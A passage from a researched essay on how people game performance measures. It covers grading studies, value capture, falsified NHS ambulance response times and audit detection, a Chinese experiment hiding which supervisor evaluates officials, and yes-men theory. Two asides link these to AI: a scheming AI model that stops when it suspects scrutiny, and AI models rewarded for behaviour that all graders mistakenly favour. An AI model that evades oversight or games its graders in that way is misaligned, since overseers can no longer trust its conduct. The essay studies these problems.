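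| Both | High | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Both | Low | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 10.1 | 9.2 |

Pupils who received only comments stayed interested and improved. Low achievers lost interest as soon as they expected more grades, which isn't surprising, since most had just received a bad one. High achievers stayed fairly interested only as long as they expected more grades. On the word puzzle, high achievers who expected grades scored about as well as those who expected comments, but Butler notes that the graded pupils found more short words and fewer long ones.

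Adding a comment to the grade didn't help much. Nearly all the pupils who received both remembered the grade, but only 45 percent remembered any part of the comment. This weakens the objection that comments worked only because they told pupils how to improve, since the pupils who received both had the same advice and mostly didn't use it.

Butler's results still call for caution. She assigned whole classes to each kind of feedback but analysed pupils individually, so with only four classes in each group, one unusually good or bad class could have influenced the results more than her statistics suggest. The last session also came only three hours after the one before. And the experiment had no group without feedback. *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation* (Butler and Nisan, 1986) reports an earlier experiment with 261 pupils that did include such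 a group, and it also found less interest after grades than after comments.

### When the grade becomes the goal

Gibbs and Simpson quote an oceanography student who had tried to understand a subject and failed the exam. For the resit he concentrated on passing and scored 96 percent. "I still don't understand the subject", he said, "so it defeated the object, in a way." Learning to pass the exam hadn't made him value passing in place of understanding.

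The sociologist Robert Merton described people who do make that substitution. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), he argued that a bureaucracy needs reliable staff, so it trains them to follow its rules strictly. Over time the staff come to treat the rules as absolute and lose sight of what the rules are for. They then apply them rigidly to cases that nobody foresaw, and the training that makes the office efficient in general makes it inefficient in those cases. Merton called this the displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had flown over the South Pole with Admiral Byrd's American expedition. Officials refused him citizenship because his time in Antarctica had broken the five years of continuous residence that the law required.

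We can't tell from the ruling whether those officials had internalized the rule. Merton noted that salaries, pensions and promotion by seniority gave officials a reason to conform, and a clerk who thought the decision absurd might have made it anyway to stay out of trouble. Merton offered no systematic data, and he ended his essay with open questions, including whether bureaucracies select people with certain personalities or change the people who work in them.

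In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a more recent account of how a metric can become a goal. Value capture occurs when people with rich, subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their reasoning. His examples include grade point averages and step counts on fitness trackers. Someone who buys a tracker to become healthier might end up pacing the kitchen at 11 p.m. to reach 10,000 steps. Nguyen objects that institutions design such numbers to be easy to collect and compare across many people, so someone who adopts one as a goal stops adapting their values to their own life. In *The Score* (2026), he asks why scores that are enjoyable in games can be draining at work and school. Part of his answer is that we can stop pursuing a game's goal when the game ends.

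The step counter is in some ways a better example than the grade, because usually nobody pays us to walk. A student who fights for every decimal of a GPA may want to get into medical school. Becker tells of a professor who tried to avoid grading by giving everyone in a seminar 3.5 out of 4. Two students from another department were distraught, because 3.5 was practically a failing grade there. They might have come to care about the number itself, or they might have known exactly how it would hurt their prospects. To tell which, we would need to see whether they still cared about a grade that no one else would see and that affected nothing.

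### Whether rewards weaken interest

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether rewards reduce interest in a task. In a typical experiment, researchers pay some people to solve interesting puzzles and ask others to solve them for nothing. They then leave each person alone with more puzzles and some magazines, and record how long the person works on the puzzles without pay.

Judy Cameron and W. David Pierce combined the results of about a hundred such studies in 1994 and concluded that rewards did little harm. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan disagreed in a 1999 review of 128 experiments. They found that tangible rewards, such as money or prizes, reduced the time people later chose to spend on an interesting task by about a third of a standard deviation, while praise increased it by a similar amount. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, they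 called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed, partly because it had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones. Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce replied in 2001 with a new analysis subtitled "The Myth Continues".

Both sides find that praise tends to raise interest, and that promising people a prize just for doing something they already enjoy tends to lower it. They disagree about rewards that depend on how well someone does. Cameron's team found that these leave interest unchanged or increase it. Deci's team found that they reduce it, and that the reduction was largest, at nearly 0.9 standard deviations, where people did less well and received less than the full reward. School grades are part of this dispute because they depend on performance and most pupils don't get the top one. Pulfrey, Darnon and Butera (2013), in *Autonomy and Task Performance*, still called using grades to motivate an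 unresolved controversy.

In 2014, Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford analyzed 183 studies of performance and found that people who were more interested in a task did better at it, whether or not there was an incentive. Interest mattered less when the incentive depended directly on performance. Interest predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted quantity, which fits the short words that Butler's graded pupils produced. Much of this evidence is correlational, so some people may have become interested because they were already good at the task.

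This research is about whether people lose interest in the task. Value capture is the further claim that they come to care about the score for itself. A pupil could stop enjoying puzzles without starting to love grades. Butler's high achievers come closest to showing both. Visiting psychology students gave them grades that, as far as Butler describes, didn't count toward anything, yet the pupils' interest depended partly on whether more grades were coming. Butler thinks they wanted to show their ability, which would make even these grades a means to something else.

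### Whether the habit outlasts school

Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, argues in *The Lesson to Unlearn* (2019) that the most harmful thing people learn at school is how to get good grades. He calls most school tests "hackable" because students can do well on them without learning what they are supposed to measure. He noticed that young founders kept asking him for the trick to raising money. When he told them that the best way to convince investors was to build a company that was doing well, they asked for the trick to that. He concluded that years of tests had trained them to look for tricks.

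Graham's evidence is his own extensive experience with founders, which is hard to interpret. Many of them had presumably done well at selective universities, which admit people partly for being good at tests, so selection might explain the pattern even if school didn't change anyone. Incentives might explain it too, because a founder with ten minutes to impress an investor has good reason to ask what investors like to hear.

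Research on students offers little direct support for the claim that the habit lasts into a career. Butler found lower interest on the same day that pupils received their last grades, which doesn't show a lasting effect, and nobody appears to have followed students like Edinburgh's cue-seekers into their working lives. The Kansas study casts some doubt on the strongest version of the claim, because students who worked for grades in their courses behaved quite differently in campus politics and with their friends. They seem to have been responding to the classroom, and might have stopped when they left it. But Graham could reply that many workplaces are run like classrooms, so the habit would rarely have a chance to fade.

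## Waiting-time and ambulance targets in England

In 2001 the British government began giving every hospital trust in England a yearly rating of zero to three stars, and in 2002 it extended the scheme to ambulance trusts. Trusts are the public bodies that run these services for the tax-funded National Health Service (NHS). Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, describe the scheme as a system of targets combined with "an element of terror".

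The ratings drew on about 50 measures, but a few key targets counted most. The best-known limit, four hours in an emergency department, dates from a government plan of 2000, according to The King's Fund's *What does the NHS England review of waiting times mean*. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, by 2004 hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and this requirement later fell to 95 percent. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75 percent of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. A trust that reached fewer than 65 percent in time got no stars.

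Poor ratings threatened managers' jobs and reputations, and also affected ordinary staff. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, recount that the health secretary called the 12 zero-star hospitals of 2001 the "dirty dozen", and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the *Sun* attacked the heads of nine zero-star hospitals across two pages. Nurses at one zero-star hospital asked for changing rooms because strangers were accosting them in the street when they wore their uniforms.

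The government set the eight-minute target in 1996, years before ambulance trusts joined the ratings, so we can see roughly what the star ratings added. The table uses Bevan and Hamblin's figures for 32 trusts in 2000–01 and 31 in 2004–05. Category B calls are serious but not immediately life-threatening, and category C calls are neither serious nor immediately life-threatening. The longer response-time limit was 14 minutes in towns and 19 in the countryside.

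| Standard | Place in the star ratings | Trusts meeting it, 2000–01 | Trusts meeting it, 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Key target | 19 | 25 |
| 95% of category B and C calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target until 2004 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of category B and C calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

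Trusts improved most on the standard that put their stars most at risk. The government wanted some of this, since the categories are meant to get crews to the sickest people first. In the third row, performance worsened when the government dropped the target, which looks like a small version of the changed-evaluator test. But the number of trusts meeting the target had been falling since 2001–02, so dropping it may have made little difference.

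Wales had the same eight-minute target but no star ratings. When its ambulance service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered it to 65 percent and then to 60, and the service missed those too. Bevan and Hamblin think English trusts improved mainly because their managers feared public shame, though they admit they can't separate this from the fear of dismissal.

### Eight minutes on the clock

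The target had a good medical reason behind it. Bevan and Hamblin cite Scottish data on people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and whom an ambulance reached within 14 minutes. Only 6 percent survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that 8 to 10 percent would have survived if the ambulances had come within eight or five minutes. But the time that a trust reported for a call depended on several steps, and staff could influence the result at each of them:

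1. A caller dialled 999 and the control room took the details. The clock was supposed to start once staff had those details. A government audit later found that some trusts had deliberately set their systems to wait for a detailed diagnosis, while others hadn't synchronised their clocks, according to Public Finance's *Trusts misreported response times* (2006).
2. The control room put the call in a category. Trusts decided for themselves what counted as life-threatening, and the share of calls in category A ranged from under 10 percent at some trusts to over 50 percent at others.
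3. The control room sent help, and the clock stopped when the first responder arrived. A paramedic on a motorcycle counted, as did an approved police officer or firefighter. This was often sensible, because a defibrillator on a motorcycle can restart a heart. But services also sent too many vehicles to one incident, a practice that the Public Accounts Committee's *Committee publishes report on transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011) blames on the focus on response times.
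4. The trust recorded the time, and sometimes a member of staff "corrected" it afterwards.

The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the NHS at the time, discovered the corrections by examining the distribution of recorded response times. If a trust records its times honestly, the number of calls should decline gradually as response times get longer, with some random variation. In about a third of trusts, the records had a break at eight minutes. The most striking case had a tall spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. The obvious explanation is that staff had rewritten times of a little over eight minutes, since neither traffic nor illness changes at exactly that point.

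The inspectors checked this with a regression that used the number of calls with response times between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the trusts with a significant break, the recorded number fell outside the 95 percent prediction interval. Any rewritten calls would also have raised the count before eight minutes, and therefore the prediction, so the test is better evidence that staff moved calls than of how many they moved. One trust had a spike at every whole minute, and the inspectors concluded that its staff were just rounding.

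### Why the cut-off mattered

Suppose a trust answers 1,000 category A calls and reaches 730 of them within eight minutes. The response times for another 20 are between 8:01 and 8:30. If a clerk rewrites those 20 times as 7:59, the trust's result rises from 73 to 75 percent and it meets the target, but its average response time falls by at most about 0.6 seconds. A trust judged by its average would therefore gain almost nothing from the change. To improve the average by 30 seconds, the clerk would have to take 30 seconds off every call, or five minutes off one call in ten.

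A cut-off also leaves out most of what matters to patients. Arriving in nine minutes instead of 13 did not help an ambulance trust meet the eight-minute target, and neither did arriving in five instead of seven. Ambulance staff commonly complained that reaching a patient in 8.01 minutes and saving them counted as a failure. Some alleged that trusts had moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more calls in time. American schools faced a similar incentive to concentrate on pupils near the pass mark.

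The 75 percent requirement was a second cut-off, and Bevan and Hood argue that ambulance trusts tried to meet it but not to exceed it. The government could have raised each trust's target whenever the trust did well, but that would have given trusts a reason to limit their improvement. Soviet factory managers learned to beat their plan by 5 percent and never by 25, because planners based next year's plan on this year's output.

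In October 2017 England replaced the eight-minute standard for the most urgent ambulance calls with an average of seven minutes and a requirement to reach nine in ten within 15, according to the East of England Ambulance Service. This makes it less useful to alter the recorded times of a few calls near the cutoff, but an average can still be gamed, since starting every clock 30 seconds late lowers it by 30 seconds. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* warns that crews could also meet the new targets by turning up and doing little.

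The King's Fund cites a 2009 analysis in which 66 percent of patients admitted from emergency departments left the department in the last ten minutes before the four-hour deadline. This is weaker evidence of falsification than the ambulance spike, because a doctor who sees that a patient has waited three hours and 50 minutes can really find them a bed, whereas an ambulance crew in traffic can't easily aim to arrive in 7 minutes and 55 seconds.

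Hospitals found other ways to meet their targets. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until the emergency department could be sure of seeing them within four hours. Doctors reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. To meet a separate target for finding patients a bed, staff moved trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds.

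The worst case that Bevan and Hood describe involved accurate figures. A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would predict. According to its incident records, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Visionary's *Hidden NHS eye care delays risk avoidable sight loss for patients* reports that England still has no requirement to publish follow-up waits. It draws on a report that also calls for more use of independent providers.

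### Saints, honest triers, reactive gamers and rational maniacs

Bevan and Hood wanted to know how many people in the health service would respond to targets by gaming them. They distinguished four kinds of worker or organisation:

- **Saints** may not share all of the government's goals, but they report their own failings without being asked. St George's, a hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work itself.
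- **Honest triers** broadly share the government's goals. They don't volunteer their failures, but they don't disguise them either. The Bristol Royal Infirmary made no attempt to hide a very high death rate in its heart surgery on children.
- **Reactive gamers** also broadly share the goals, but they game the targets when they have a reason and an opportunity. The government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, so some practices stopped taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead.
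- **Rational maniacs** don't share the goals, and they manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. The family doctor Harold Shipman killed at least 215 of his patients, and seemed able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion, as researchers fear a scheming AI model might.

Honest triers and reactive gamers want much the same things, so altered records, like altered answer sheets, don't reveal how much the staff care.

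Bevan and Hood had examples of each kind but no good evidence of how common each was. In the studies they cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations had gamed their figures. The lower figure matches a spot check in which auditors found deliberate misreporting at three of 41 hospital trusts. The upper figure matches the third of ambulance trusts with altered response times. These are shares of trusts, so they reveal little about individuals. An ambulance trust with a spike at eight minutes might employ two clerks who rewrote times and several hundred people who never touched the records. Bevan and Hood gave the Scottish verdict of "not proven" on whether saints and honest triers were in the majority.

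They also argued that targets turn honest workers into gamers, because people learn that they lose out if they don't game. This is plausible, but they had no count of gamers from before the star ratings, and nobody had followed individual workers. The share of gamers could also have risen without anyone changing, if honest managers missed more targets and lost their jobs more often.

### Evidence of real improvement

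Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the four-hour limit using data from all 155 English hospital trusts. According to their working paper, they looked for signs that hospitals had taken effort away from unmeasured work or made their measured results look better than they were. They found no evidence of either, and waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006.

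This seems to contradict the reports of queuing ambulances and cancelled operations. But those reports came from inspections and surveys of doctors, which can show that a practice existed but not how common it was. National statistics can miss something that happened at only a few hospitals or that no available measure picks up.

A survey of patients provides an independent measure. In 2002–03, 69 percent said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department. In 2004–05, 77 percent did, while the official figure was 96 percent. Patients can misremember how long they waited, but their answers suggest that waits did get shorter and that the official figures made the service look better than it was.

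In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared waits for planned treatment, such as hip replacements, in England and Scotland, which had a similar health service but didn't adopt the same regime. They used a method called difference-in-differences. If the share of patients waiting over a year fell by 8 percentage points in England and rose by 2 in Scotland, for example, the estimated effect of the targets would be a 10-point reduction. The researchers made the comparison for waits of over six, nine and 12 months. The size of the effect differed between published and unpublished data, but in both cases the English regime reduced long waits relative to Scotland.

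The method assumes that waits in the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel. England's health service also received large funding increases in these years, which may account for some of the improvement.

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) estimate that the four-hour limit cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes and reduced mortality by 14 percent. They estimated how many patients would have left in each interval without the limit and compared this with the actual pattern, in which more patients than expected left just before four hours and fewer just after. If hospitals had only falsified departure times, we would not expect fewer deaths.

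Doctors also ordered more treatment and admitted more patients under the policy, so it isn't obvious what saved lives. In their 2018 working paper, Gruber and colleagues attribute the fall in mortality to shorter waits. Mortality fell most among the patient groups whose waits fell most, and the fall was unrelated to the rise in their admissions. In a VoxEU column, they caution that this comparison isn't causal. In *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, Black (2022) cites studies from Canada and England that also link longer waits to more deaths. Gruber and colleagues accept that the target distorted medical decisions but conclude that it saved lives at a reasonable cost.

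### How real gains and false records went together

The inspectors estimated that altering times improved an ambulance trust's result by 2 to 6 percent, according to Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003). Bevan and Hamblin put the total improvement since 1999 at up to 20 percent. For example, a trust might have gone from reaching 55 percent of calls within eight minutes to reaching 70 percent by managing its crews better, and then altered times to report 76 percent. Most of its gain would be real, but it would have met the 75 percent target only because of the altered times.

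A badly run ambulance service can save minutes by matching its shifts to the busiest hours. After that, gaining a few more percentage points may require new vehicles and more staff, while rewriting a response time of 8:10 requires neither. The same managers under the same pressure might therefore improve the service at first and later alter its records.

An evaluation by MCRU (2002) found that Staffordshire's ambulance service had based crews outside their stations, recruited first responders and changed how its control room worked. It also found that the service had recorded a small proportion of response times as shorter than they were, but estimated that it was still reaching at least 75 percent of emergencies within eight minutes. Four years later, government auditors named Staffordshire as one of the trusts that had mismanaged their data, mainly by changing a call's category afterwards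 to fit the response time.

The people who altered the records may have had motives other than saving their own jobs. Jocelyn Cornwell, the inspectorate's acting chief executive, said staff had most often felt pressure to give the right answer, or had acted out of misplaced loyalty and pride because they wanted their trust to look good. Pride in a trust's results is closer to internalization than anything in the Chicago cheating data, though Cornwell was interpreting other people's motives.

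In Wiltshire, control-room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had identified the service as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and its leadership had changed at least twice since then, so the cause was probably not any one manager's character.

### What audits could detect

The inspectors' test could detect when staff had changed a call's recorded response time to bring it under eight minutes. It couldn't detect a clock that started 30 seconds late on every call, because that shifts the whole curve of response times and leaves it smooth. It also couldn't show whether a trust had moved its ambulances out of the villages, since the recorded times would be true. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms chose a call's category based on how quickly a crew could get there, but the inspectors found hard evidence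 of this only once.

Intent was even harder to establish. The Independent's *Ambulance trusts 'give false 999 figures'* reported that inspectors couldn't tell whether the errors they found came from deliberate fiddling or poor recording systems. The 2006 audit revealed more because whistle-blowers at one trust had contacted the NHS's fraud investigators. It found misreporting at six of the 31 trusts, at least three of which inspectors had already caught in 2002 and 2003. The health department then arranged for software suppliers to stop trusts from changing their own control-room systems.

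Bevan and Hood complain of an "audit hole", because much of the data came from the organisations it was used to judge and nobody checked it systematically. They suggest that the government may have preferred not to look, since good figures helped it too. In 2003 the Treasury rejected a call by MPs to let the National Audit Office examine departments' target data, saying that existing checks were adequate (Public Finance's *Treasury rebuffs calls for more scrutiny of Whitehall targets* (2003)). Bevan and Hood recommend visiting organisations in person and keeping them partly uncertain about how and when they will be measured. A statistical check run on old records would have exposed the GP Harold Shipman in 1988, but they think he would have kept his killings below the threshold if he had known it.

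The star ratings ended in 2005, and English trusts have since openly missed many of their targets. In December 2014 ambulances reached only 61.1 percent of calls in the larger of the two most urgent groups within eight minutes (NHS England, 2014). Ambulance services have consistently missed the newer targets since early 2021 (Nuffield Trust, *Ambulance response times*, 2025). In hospitals, 22 percent of patients were waiting more than six weeks for diagnostic tests by July 2025, against a standard of 1 percent, according to figures from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported by the optometrists' association (AOP, 2025). Reporting these misses doesn't show that staff have become more honest, because altering records to gain 6 points could lift a trust at 70 percent past the ambulance target but would still leave one at 61 percent well short.

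## Civil servants who know, or do not know, who will review them

Bevan and Hood wanted governments to keep the people they measure partly uncertain about how and when they would be measured. A field experiment in rural China tried something related, leaving some junior officials uncertain about who would judge their work. It is probably the closest that research on people at work has come to the changed-evaluator test. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment. Each official had two supervisors, one of whom was randomly chosen to evaluate her, and only some officials knew which one. Those who knew and those who didn't were otherwise alike on average, so later differences between them most likely came from what they knew.

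### Effort aimed at the decision-maker

The theory is older. In a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts define influence costs as the losses that arise when people inside an organisation try to sway its decisions for their own benefit. These include whatever the organisation spends to limit such efforts. They think these costs help to explain why big firms don't simply replace markets, since people have a reason to lobby a boss who has the power to decide.

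These efforts are called influence activities. Some are productive, such as putting extra work into a task that the evaluator can see. Others, such as making the evaluator's tea or collecting his children from school, do nothing for the organisation. Even the productive kind can be wasteful if it crowds out more important work that he doesn't see.

Economists had plenty of theory about employees currying favour with their bosses, but little firm evidence. People tend to hide it, and someone who makes the boss's tea may just be friendly.

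### Two supervisors and a random draw

The officials belonged to a national programme that hires more than 30,000 college graduates a year to work in rural townships on two-year contracts. Some are clerks working on poverty relief or farming, and others teach in primary schools or work as nurses in clinics. Most want a permanent government job afterwards, and about 40 percent in the two provinces get one. Their work is too varied for the government to compare them by numbers, so it relies on a supervisor's opinion.

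Each graduate has two supervisors because Chinese government bodies have both a party leader and an administrative leader. In a township the two roles overlap heavily, and both leaders assign work. Normally only one evaluates the graduate, who knows from the start which one. The researchers learned in interviews that the government preferred a single evaluator because two leaders might disagree sharply about the same person, which could cause political or legal trouble.

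The experiment covered all 3,785 of these graduates in two provinces, which J-PAL's *Testing Alternative Job Evaluation Schemes to Improve Civil Servants' Work Performance* identifies as Henan and Guangdong. In September 2017 each graduate received a letter, and the provincial government confirmed its contents in a stamped notice. Two-thirds learned the name of the supervisor whose opinion would count. The other third learned that a random draw at the end of the cycle would decide which of their two supervisors' opinions would count, so as far as they knew, the evaluator had not yet been chosen. The researchers didn't tell supervisors or colleagues who the evaluators were. In June 2018 they surveyed each graduate, both supervisors and up to five colleagues, who answered anonymously.

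By then about a quarter of the graduates had dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors had moved to another post. Not telling graduates who would evaluate them didn't affect how many dropped out.

### Courting a known evaluator

Both supervisors rated each graduate from 1 to 7. When the graduates knew which supervisor would evaluate them, he rated them more highly than the other did. Passing the role from one supervisor to the other shifted the gap between their ratings by 0.31 points. On average, the evaluator's ratings were higher by only about half that, roughly 0.16 points, because the shift includes both the first supervisor's lead when he has the role and the second's lead when he takes over. J-PAL instead describes the evaluator as scoring graduates 0.31 points higher. *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (VoxDev, 2022), an earlier account by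 the researchers, gives a simple average gap of 0.22. When the graduates didn't know who would evaluate them, the evaluator's ratings were not detectably higher.

Civil servants gained modestly by courting the evaluator. Each extra point the evaluator gave was associated with a chance of a permanent job about 7 percentage points higher, while the other supervisor's rating made no clear difference. If that relationship is causal, an advantage of 0.16 points raised that chance by about one percentage point.

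The graduates' answers suggest how they gained the advantage. They said that a supervisor had assigned 3 percentage points more of their tasks when he was the known evaluator than when he wasn't, and they were 7 points more likely to name one of his tasks as their most important. They also reported improving more in the areas he cared about. These patterns didn't appear among graduates who didn't know their evaluator. The supervisors reported no difference in how many tasks they assigned, so knowing the evaluator probably changed which tasks the graduates noticed and worked on.

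The evidence of flattery is thinner, because nobody observed it directly. About 15 percent of graduates said that handling their relationship with their supervisors was the hardest part of the job, and those who knew their evaluator were 3 percentage points more likely to say so. Known evaluators also rated graduates from their own home county 0.19 points higher. This didn't happen when the graduate didn't know who the evaluator was, though it should have if evaluators simply favoured people from home. De Janvry and colleagues infer that a shared home county made an evaluator easier to court.

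Colleagues seem to have noticed some of this. According to J-PAL, when graduates did not know who their evaluator was, 54 percent of their colleagues guessed that the evaluator would give the higher rating. That share was 5.8 percentage points higher when the graduates knew.

### Better work, but the same official rating

The table shows how results changed when the researchers hid the evaluator's identity. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

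| Measure | Change with a hidden evaluator | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1–7) | +0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 |
| Colleagues who would recommend a permanent job | +3.5 points | 1.3 to 5.7 |
| Other supervisor's rating (1–7) | +0.22 | 0.10 to 0.33 |
| Evaluator's rating (1–7) | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Monthly pay, all graduates | +49 yuan | 5 to 93 |
| Monthly pay, nurses | +116 yuan | −6 to 237 |

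Hiding the evaluator's identity hardly changed the evaluator's rating, which was the only measure that counted officially. A provincial government that looked only at this rating would have concluded that hiding the identity achieved very little. The improvement appeared only in the independent measures in the table.

The researchers use a model to explain why this could happen. Suppose an hour of work that both supervisors value raises the rating each gives by 0.8 points. An hour spent on one supervisor's favourite project, or on flattering him, raises his rating by 1 point and does nothing for the other's. A graduate who knows her evaluator gains more by courting him. If each supervisor has a 50 percent chance of being the evaluator, an hour of courting adds only 0.5 points on average, while an hour of shared work still adds 0.8, so she does more shared work. The supervisor who isn't the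 evaluator rates her higher because she no longer neglects him. The evaluator gets more of the shared work but less special attention, so his rating could rise or fall.

### What the ratings can and cannot separate

Among graduates who knew their evaluator, about two-thirds of their supervisors said they hadn't known whether they were the evaluator until after they had finished rating. The gap was almost the same whether they had known or not, so it probably didn't arise because evaluators felt responsible for a graduate's career and rated her generously.

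We still can't tell from the gap between supervisors how much of the evaluator's higher opinion came from useful work and how much from flattery. The colleagues' ratings are imperfect too, because colleagues who could see a graduate courting the boss might have marked her down out of irritation, even if she worked as hard as anyone. They were also generous. On average, 71 percent of a graduate's colleagues placed her in the top tenth of the organisation. This generosity should affect both groups equally, but irritation would make hiding the evaluator's identity look more useful than it was.

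Pay is a useful check because bonuses depended on things like attendance and overtime, which colleagues' feelings shouldn't have affected. Pay was about 2.3 percent higher when employees didn't know who would evaluate them. Nurses earned about 20 yuan for each extra night shift, so their increase would amount to nearly six more shifts a month. But that estimate comes from only 193 nurses, and its range includes zero. Working more shifts also doesn't necessarily mean giving better care.

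The experiment is much stronger evidence about what the graduates' conduct depended on. The graduates knew their evaluator had been chosen at random, so they had no reason to think his tasks mattered more to the township than the other supervisor's. Their conduct still depended on which supervisor was chosen, as we would expect from evaluator orientation. Selection can't easily explain the difference, because the graduates were assigned to groups at random and similar numbers left each group.

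Hiding the evaluator's identity doesn't necessarily make people less keen to please evaluators. Graduates in the hidden group may have been just as keen, but had two people to please instead of one. The experiment also doesn't show whether any of the graduates had come to value the evaluator's approval for itself, because the researchers didn't follow their conduct after his opinion stopped mattering.

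### Telling the boss what he already believes

Workers can also please an evaluator by agreeing with him. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how this can happen even when the firm only wants its workers to make an effort. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* outlines the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of a number he needs, and a worker can investigate to get a better estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only judge her work by how close her answer is to his own.

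Suppose a worker is reporting how many jobs a training scheme created, and her boss privately thinks it was 140. He offers her a bonus of 1,000 yuan, minus 10 yuan for every job by which her report differs from his estimate. This gives her a reason to investigate, since careful work should bring her closer to the truth, and his estimate is probably near the truth too.

Her survey suggests 100 jobs. If she knows nothing about his opinion, 100 is also her best guess at his estimate, so she reports it and earns 600 yuan. If she overhears a remark suggesting that he believes the figure is 140, and the remark is about as good a guide to his estimate as her survey, her best guess becomes 120. She reports that and earns 800 yuan. If she knew his estimate for certain, she could skip the survey, report 140 and earn the full 1,000.

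The boss now thinks a separate investigation has come out fairly close to his own view, when the two agree partly because she shifted her report towards it. He can't correct for this unless he knows what she overheard. A flat salary would remove her reason to conform, but also her reason to do a careful survey. Prendergast finds that a firm may still do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argue that when supervisors play favourites, firms will make pay depend less on performance and rely more on bureaucratic rules. They say that monitoring the supervisors directly also causes problems, including creating yes men.

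Hiding which boss will evaluate the worker in this example might help her be honest, but only if the possible evaluators disagree. If one boss believes 80 and the other 140, she can't rely on a hint about one boss's belief, because the other may judge her. If both believe 140, she gains as much as before by shifting her report toward 140. The Chinese experiment didn't test this, because it measured effort and performance, not whether graduates told their supervisors unwelcome things.

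### Where hiding the evaluator might fail

The graduates knew both people who might judge them. With ten possible evaluators, an hour spent courting one of them would help a graduate only a tenth as much as courting a known evaluator, so a larger pool could work better if everyone in it knew the graduate's work. But hiding the evaluator's identity encourages graduates to do whatever all the possible evaluators like, which the model assumes is useful work. If both supervisors had been impressed by thick reports, the graduates might have written thicker reports. Developers who hide the grader from an AI model could likewise end up rewarding behavior that all their graders mistakenly favor.

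In their 2020 working paper, de Janvry and colleagues found that hiding the evaluator's identity worked better when the two supervisors agreed on what good performance was, assigned similar amounts of work and were about equally well informed about the graduate. In the published article, they add that naming the evaluator may be at least as good if one supervisor is clearly the better judge and the organisation can tell which.

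The graduates were also about 25 years old on average and competing for jobs they badly wanted. An official with a permanent post has less to gain from either supervisor, so hiding which one is the evaluator might matter less. But experience may also make people better at influencing those above them. De Janvry and colleagues cite a study of the Nigerian civil service by Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger, in which organisations that used more incentives and monitoring completed fewer public projects, especially where the staff were more experienced. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that officials learn over time to influence their superiors.

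Yanhui Wu's study of a Chinese newspaper found that reporters did better work when mid-level and top editors both made editorial decisions. This evidence from another kind of workplace gives some support for dividing the power to judge, though Wu didn't test what happens when people don't know who will judge them. According to J-PAL, the researchers who ran the civil servant trial have kept working with the two provinces on the new evaluation methods and on possible further trials. The first trial lasted only nine months, which may not have been long enough for graduates to learn what would please both supervisors.

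## Sales quotas at Wells Fargo and audits in a call centre

Branch staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had numerical sales targets, whereas the graduates in the Chinese experiment had to work out what would please a supervisor. Managers at the bank checked the sales totals every day. Between 2002 and 2016, thousands of branch staff tried to reach their targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for or didn't need.

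The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, took action against Wells Fargo in 2016. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings in the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2016). Its independent directors then investigated with the law firm Shearman & Sterling and published the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal cases, and in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* it admitted a long statement of facts.

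### From the annual plan to the branch

Cross-selling means selling more products to existing customers. Wells Fargo told investors that it sold people only what they needed, and cited the average number of products per household as proof of its success. Growth in that number affected the pay of some executives, including the head of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches.

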